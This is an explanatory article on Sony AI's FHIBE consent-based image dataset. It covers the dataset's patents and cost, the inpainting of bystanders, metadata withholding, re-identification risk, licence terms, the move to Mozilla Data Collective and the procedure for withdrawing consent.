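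Xiang told AIhub that FHIBE should make it much easier for others to "copy, paste, and scale up" the method. Sony's patent applications could complicate this. It applied in the United States in August 2023, with Xiang and Andrews as the inventors, and later in China and Europe. According to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*, all three applications were still pending when the *Nature* paper came out. They cover aspects of how Sony AI specified and annotated the dataset. A company that wanted to follow the specifications closely would have reason to ask a lawyer first, although patent offices may narrow or reject the applications, and Sony may never enforce a patent against other dataset builders. The description does not mention the consent process or the pay rule, so those parts are probably free to copy.

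Cost is a bigger obstacle for training data, which usually requires far more images than testing. At $29.90 per image, a dataset the size of FFHQ (70,000 images) would cost about $2.1 million, excluding fixed costs and staff. A large company could afford that, but a billion images would cost about $30 billion. Later projects could lower the price by reusing Sony AI's forms and checks, and a training set might not need such strict specifications. Even so, Xiang and colleagues accept that collecting data this way at the scale AI training requires needs further research. Xiang hopes that developers will also learn to train good models on less data, so that the two sides can "meet in the middle".

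False submissions would be another problem in a dataset of one million people. Sony AI's most careful search was too slow to cover even FHIBE's images. If 3.5% of the million people had suspicious submissions, 35,000 people might appear in the dataset without having agreed to, and checking them by hand would be a huge task.

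## Removing private details, limiting use and withdrawing consent

Bystanders in the photographs had not signed consent forms, and image subjects needed protection after publication, including a way to withdraw consent. Sony AI removed private details from the pictures, restricted what users could do with them and promised to delete participants' data on request. It set up these arrangements for the November 2025 release, but has since moved FHIBE to another host, Mozilla Data Collective, and cancelled the original users' licences, so some of the rules may have changed.

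### Painting over bystanders and documents

Annotators first marked the bystanders and private details that had to be removed. They traced each bystander's outline or drew a box around the area, for example when there was a crowd. Hutiri and Hoag list 25 kinds of private detail, including licence plates, credit cards, passports, medical records, signatures, street numbers, lit phone screens and writing on whiteboards. The team chose the 25 from 42 candidates, drawn from sources such as the US Privacy Act of 1974 and the EU directive that preceded the GDPR.

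The team then used a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion to fill the marked areas with invented background. Stable Diffusion is an AI image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in steps (20 in this case) until a picture emerges. In this technique, called inpainting, the model changes only the marked areas and uses the rest of the photograph as context. The team prompted it for "a high-resolution image with no humans or people in it" and listed what to avoid in a negative prompt: "human, people, person, human body parts, android, animal".

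At each step, a model of this kind estimates the noise twice, once using the prompt (ε₊) and once using the negative prompt (ε₋). It combines the two estimates:

ε = ε₋ + w(ε₊ − ε₋).

If w is 1, the negative prompt has no effect. Higher values push the picture further from anything resembling a person. The team chose w at random between 12 and 16, about twice the usual default of 7.5.

People then checked every image for remaining private details and visible flaws. Xiang and colleagues did not want to rely on software alone because automated methods can be biased.

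Xiang and colleagues followed the earlier advice to remove bystanders completely. Automatic face blurring would have been cheaper, but a tattoo or birthmark can still identify someone whose face is blurred. Replacing the whole body removes such clues, but it also adds invented content to a photograph meant to test how models handle real scenes.

The team altered about 10% of the images, or roughly 1,000. To check whether this had damaged the dataset, it ran models on the images before and after the changes and found no significant difference in performance on four tasks: locating body joints, outlining people, detecting people and detecting faces. This is reassuring for those tasks, especially if the comparison covered only the altered images, since the full dataset has nine unaltered images for every altered one, which would dilute any effect. The four tasks also don't include describing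 a whole scene, where invented background might matter more.

FHIBE was meant to avoid scraped images, but the inpainting model used to protect bystanders probably depended on them. Stable Diffusion's developers trained its early public versions on parts of LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion images and captions gathered from the web without asking the people shown. Xiang and colleagues don't specify which version they used or what they fine-tuned it on, but a fine-tuned model has already learned from its original training data. This doesn't put any scraped photographs into FHIBE, but it shows how hard it is to avoid them in every tool used to build a dataset.

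In *What is FHIBE?*, Sony AI describes the bystanders as "fully anonymized". That can be true only of the public version, because Hutiri and Hoag confirm that Sony AI has kept the raw data. They don't explain why, though the company might need the originals to correct a faulty redaction. The bystanders never agreed to Sony AI keeping their pictures, and most have no way of knowing that it has them.

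### What the public version reveals

FHIBE has to show people's faces and bodies because it is used to test how models handle them. Sony AI therefore protected image subjects by withholding or blurring other information about them.

| Information | What users receive |
|---|---|
| Name, email address and consent form | Nothing (Sony AI stores these separately) |
| Date of the photograph | Month and year |
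| Time of day | A six-hour window |
| Disability, pregnancy, height, weight and family ties between subjects | Totals for the whole dataset |
| Answers that participants typed in their own words | "Not listed" |
| Age, pronouns, ancestry, nationality, skin tone and facial marks | Details for each person |

Sony AI also removed the hidden data that cameras attach to photographs, which can include the exact GPS position. Hutiri and Hoag write that users see the city and country instead, but the supplement by Xiang and colleagues lists only region and country. The difference matters to participants in small cities, who would be easier to identify if their city were named. According to the supplement, Sony AI may also release participants' country of residence on request, although the *Nature* paper and the datasheet describe it as available only in aggregate.

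Some of the withheld details may still be visible in the photographs. A photograph can show that a woman is pregnant even though the labels omit pregnancy, and a visible wheelchair can similarly reveal a disability. Tattoos and birthmarks, which made blurring inadequate for bystanders, remain visible on image subjects and are included in their labels.

FHIBE is therefore not anonymous. Hutiri and Hoag write that anonymity "cannot be guaranteed", but they call the risk of re-identification low and say the consent form also described it as low.

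The team's tests suggest that face verification models can easily match the faces in FHIBE. Xiang and colleagues gave the models pairs of FHIBE photographs and set the threshold so that the models wrongly matched only one in 1,000 pairs of different people. CurricularFace then recognised 97% of the matching pairs for people who use "she" and 99% for people who use "he", while ArcFace recognised 87% and 98%.

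Someone with a photograph of a colleague could check whether the colleague is in FHIBE by comparing it with one picture of each of the 1,981 people. At that error rate, this would produce about two false matches, few enough to check by eye. Finding the name of a stranger in FHIBE is harder. A search through a million online photographs would produce about 1,000 false matches, though the person's age, nationality and location would help to narrow them down. Face search services such as PimEyes already let people search the web for a face. Calling the risk "low" is therefore reasonable only if few people have a reason to try.

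While checking for fraud, Sony AI removed people whose photographs it found online. This may have unintentionally reduced the risk of participants being identified, because those people would have been the easiest to trace to a name. But the remaining participants can still post the pictures they submitted on social media later.

### The original terms of use

At release, anyone could download FHIBE for free from Sony AI's website, except from countries under a US embargo. Users had to give their name, email address, organisation and intended use, and accept the terms. Xiang and colleagues write that users got access immediately, so nobody at Sony AI assessed their stated purpose first. Registration bound users to the terms and gave Sony AI a way to contact them.

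The main restrictions were:

- Users could not try to identify anyone in the dataset.
- They could not train AI on it, except to develop tools that detect or reduce bias.
- They could not use it to infer sensitive traits such as race, religion or political opinion.
- They could not use it to evaluate systems for law enforcement, emotion recognition or judging character from appearance, or certain high-risk systems in areas such as education, work and immigration.
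- They could not pass on the images or make altered versions of them, although they could add to the labels if they marked their changes.

The training ban is meant to keep test results reliable, since a model trained on FHIBE's pictures would do misleadingly well when tested on them. It is also meant to stop developers from building systems that guess someone's sexual orientation or criminality from a photograph, or image generators that reproduce a participant's likeness.

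The ban on inferring traits is harder to interpret. Hutiri and Hoag include gender among the forbidden traits, but in one of its own bias tests the team used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to sort the people in FHIBE by gender. Sony AI presumably meant to allow such tests when their purpose is to expose bias. If so, permission depends on the user's intention, which an outsider can't easily check.

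Sony AI also had little ability to detect violations. It planned to record who downloaded the dataset but, according to Hutiri and Hoag, not to track how they used it. The terms bind only people who accept them, so they would not cover someone who obtained a leaked copy. They did give Sony AI grounds to act against a user it caught, a protection participants would lack if it had simply put the pictures online. But MS-Celeb-1M also had a restrictive licence, which people ignored.

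### The move to Mozilla Data Collective

By late March 2026, Sony AI was telling new and existing users on its *Contact us* page to register and download FHIBE through Mozilla Data Collective. In its *Website Terms of Use* (2026), last updated on 8 October, Sony AI says it has terminated the licences it granted under the terms of 5 November 2025. Anyone who downloaded FHIBE from the old site must delete every copy and, if they still need the dataset, get it again through Mozilla. Their earlier duties to delete data still apply after the licence ends.

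Mozilla Data Collective, a platform for sharing AI datasets, launched in the same week as FHIBE with voice recordings from more than a million people, according to Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025). Dataset owners keep their rights and can choose a standard licence or write their own. In May 2026 the platform became a separate British company, backed by the Mozilla Foundation (2026), and introduced Request to Access, which lets owners review each applicant and their intended use before allowing a download.

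Sony AI gives no reason for the move in either notice. Mozilla's Request to Access feature would fix the biggest weakness of the original release, which had no check on users' purposes. But the feature was probably not the only reason for the move, which came at least seven weeks before Mozilla announced it. Sony AI does not say whether it has turned the feature on for FHIBE.

The new conditions are also unclear from Sony AI's website. Users must follow Mozilla's platform terms and "the applicable FHIBE dataset license", but the October terms do not reproduce that licence. Sony AI would have good reason to keep the bans on re-identification and training, since participants agreed to take part on the understanding that re-identification was banned and that the dataset had a limited purpose. On its website, Sony AI still describes FHIBE as strictly for work on fairness and bias.

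### How a withdrawal is supposed to work

FHIBE differs most from a scraped dataset in its right to withdraw, which Xiang and colleagues extended to all image subjects, wherever they live. They point out that people who sell their data rarely get this right, and that many privacy laws don't provide it, apart from the GDPR and laws modelled on it. The right therefore matters most to participants in countries with weaker laws, who might otherwise have had no legal claim to deletion. Withdrawing does not affect a participant's pay.

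The procedure below is the one that Hutiri and Hoag described in September 2025, two months before release, with details on replacements from the *Nature* paper. Suppose that a 34-year-old participant with six photographs in FHIBE wants to leave:

1. The participant writes to the email address on the consent form or uses the FHIBE website. They can ask Sony AI to delete everything or only some of their data.
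2. Sony AI checks the participant's identity and confirms that they want to withdraw.
3. Sony AI deletes the six photographs and their labels from the dataset and, "as appropriate", from its internal records.
4. The team looks for replacement photographs of someone with the same pronouns, age group and regional ancestry. Where possible, it also matches features that affect how difficult an image is for a model.
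5. Sony AI publishes a new version of FHIBE and withdraws the old one.
6. It emails users and tells them to delete the old version, or at least the affected parts.

Sony AI promised to deal with requests within 30 days for as long as the dataset is available, which is close to the GDPR's usual limit of one month. The promise applies to Sony AI's own work, and neither the datasheet nor the *Nature* paper gives a deadline for dataset users to delete their copies.

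Withdrawal is possible only because Sony AI has kept participants' names and email addresses. Destroying them would have made the pictures harder to trace, but the company would then have struggled to confirm who was asking for deletion. Storing these details separately from the pictures is a compromise between the two risks.

Replacements may be hard to find. The most obvious source is the images that the team dropped at random from groups that had more than enough. A young person with African or Asian ancestry should therefore be easy to replace, but there may be nobody to replace someone from a group with few participants. The team's face verification tests included only 11 people with ancestry in Oceania, and losing one or two would weaken an already weak comparison.

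FHIBE has 623 photographs that show both a primary and a secondary subject. If either person withdraws consent, Sony AI presumably has to remove the picture or paint over that person. Withdrawals also affect researchers, who can't rerun an old test exactly once they have deleted the version of the dataset they used. Scores from different versions may not be fully comparable.

Annotators have a narrower right. They can have their age, pronouns, ancestry and other personal details removed, but the procedure doesn't provide for deleting the outlines they drew. This is reasonable, since the outlines reveal little about who drew them.

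Even if participants never ask to leave, the project can keep their data for only 20 years, although it can continue for longer by replacing old data with new. If the period runs from collection, photographs submitted in 2023 should be deleted by 2043. That is a long time for a benchmark, since Hutiri and Hoag themselves warn that the pictures may become outdated after a decade or more.

It is unclear who now handles withdrawals. Sony AI refers questions about the dataset to Mozilla's site and keeps a form for general enquiries, but it gives no separate instructions there for participants. Sony AI is most likely still responsible, because it made the original promise and holds the names and original photographs. It also expects that Mozilla may tell it who has downloaded FHIBE, which would let it keep notifying users. However, participants who follow the notice to Mozilla may have to go back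 to Sony AI.

None of these documents reports any withdrawals, so they don't show how well the procedure works in practice. Sony AI's website still gives FHIBE's size as 10,318 images, but that doesn't rule out withdrawals, because replacing an image leaves the total unchanged.

### What withdrawal cannot undo

When they signed up, participants agreed that withdrawing would not affect publications, software or other technology that third parties had already derived from their data. For example, a developer who has used someone's photographs to train a bias-reduction tool can keep the tool. Photographs in published articles, such as the FHIBE examples in the *Nature* paper, are also likely to stay there.

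Deleting the remaining copies depends on users, and even a high rate of compliance leaves some behind. Hypothetically, if 200 people had downloaded FHIBE and each had a 98% chance of following the deletion email, about four would still have the withdrawn pictures. The users who ignore the email are also the most likely to misuse a face, since someone making deepfakes has no reason to comply.

Sony AI can also lose contact with people who have downloaded FHIBE. Under its privacy policy of November 2025, it normally keeps a downloader's details for up to two years after the person closes their account or stops communicating with it. A researcher could therefore still have an old copy after Sony AI had deleted their email address, and a participant who withdrew then could not reach that researcher through Sony AI. The move to Mozilla may have started this two-year period for everyone who used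 the old site and did not register again.

The move is a large test of deletion, because every original user must delete data, as they would if a participant withdrew. Sony AI hasn't said how many have complied, and its October terms don't require proof. It is still in a much better position than Microsoft was with MS-Celeb-1M. Microsoft took its dataset down without telling anyone to stop using it, whereas Sony AI has a list of users, a contract that requires them to delete the data and a public notice telling them to do so.

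The right to withdraw helps people least when someone else submitted their photographs without their knowledge. Xiang and colleagues cite possible fraud as a further reason to allow withdrawal, but these people would first have to discover that they were in FHIBE, then prove their identity to a company whose records contain someone else's name.
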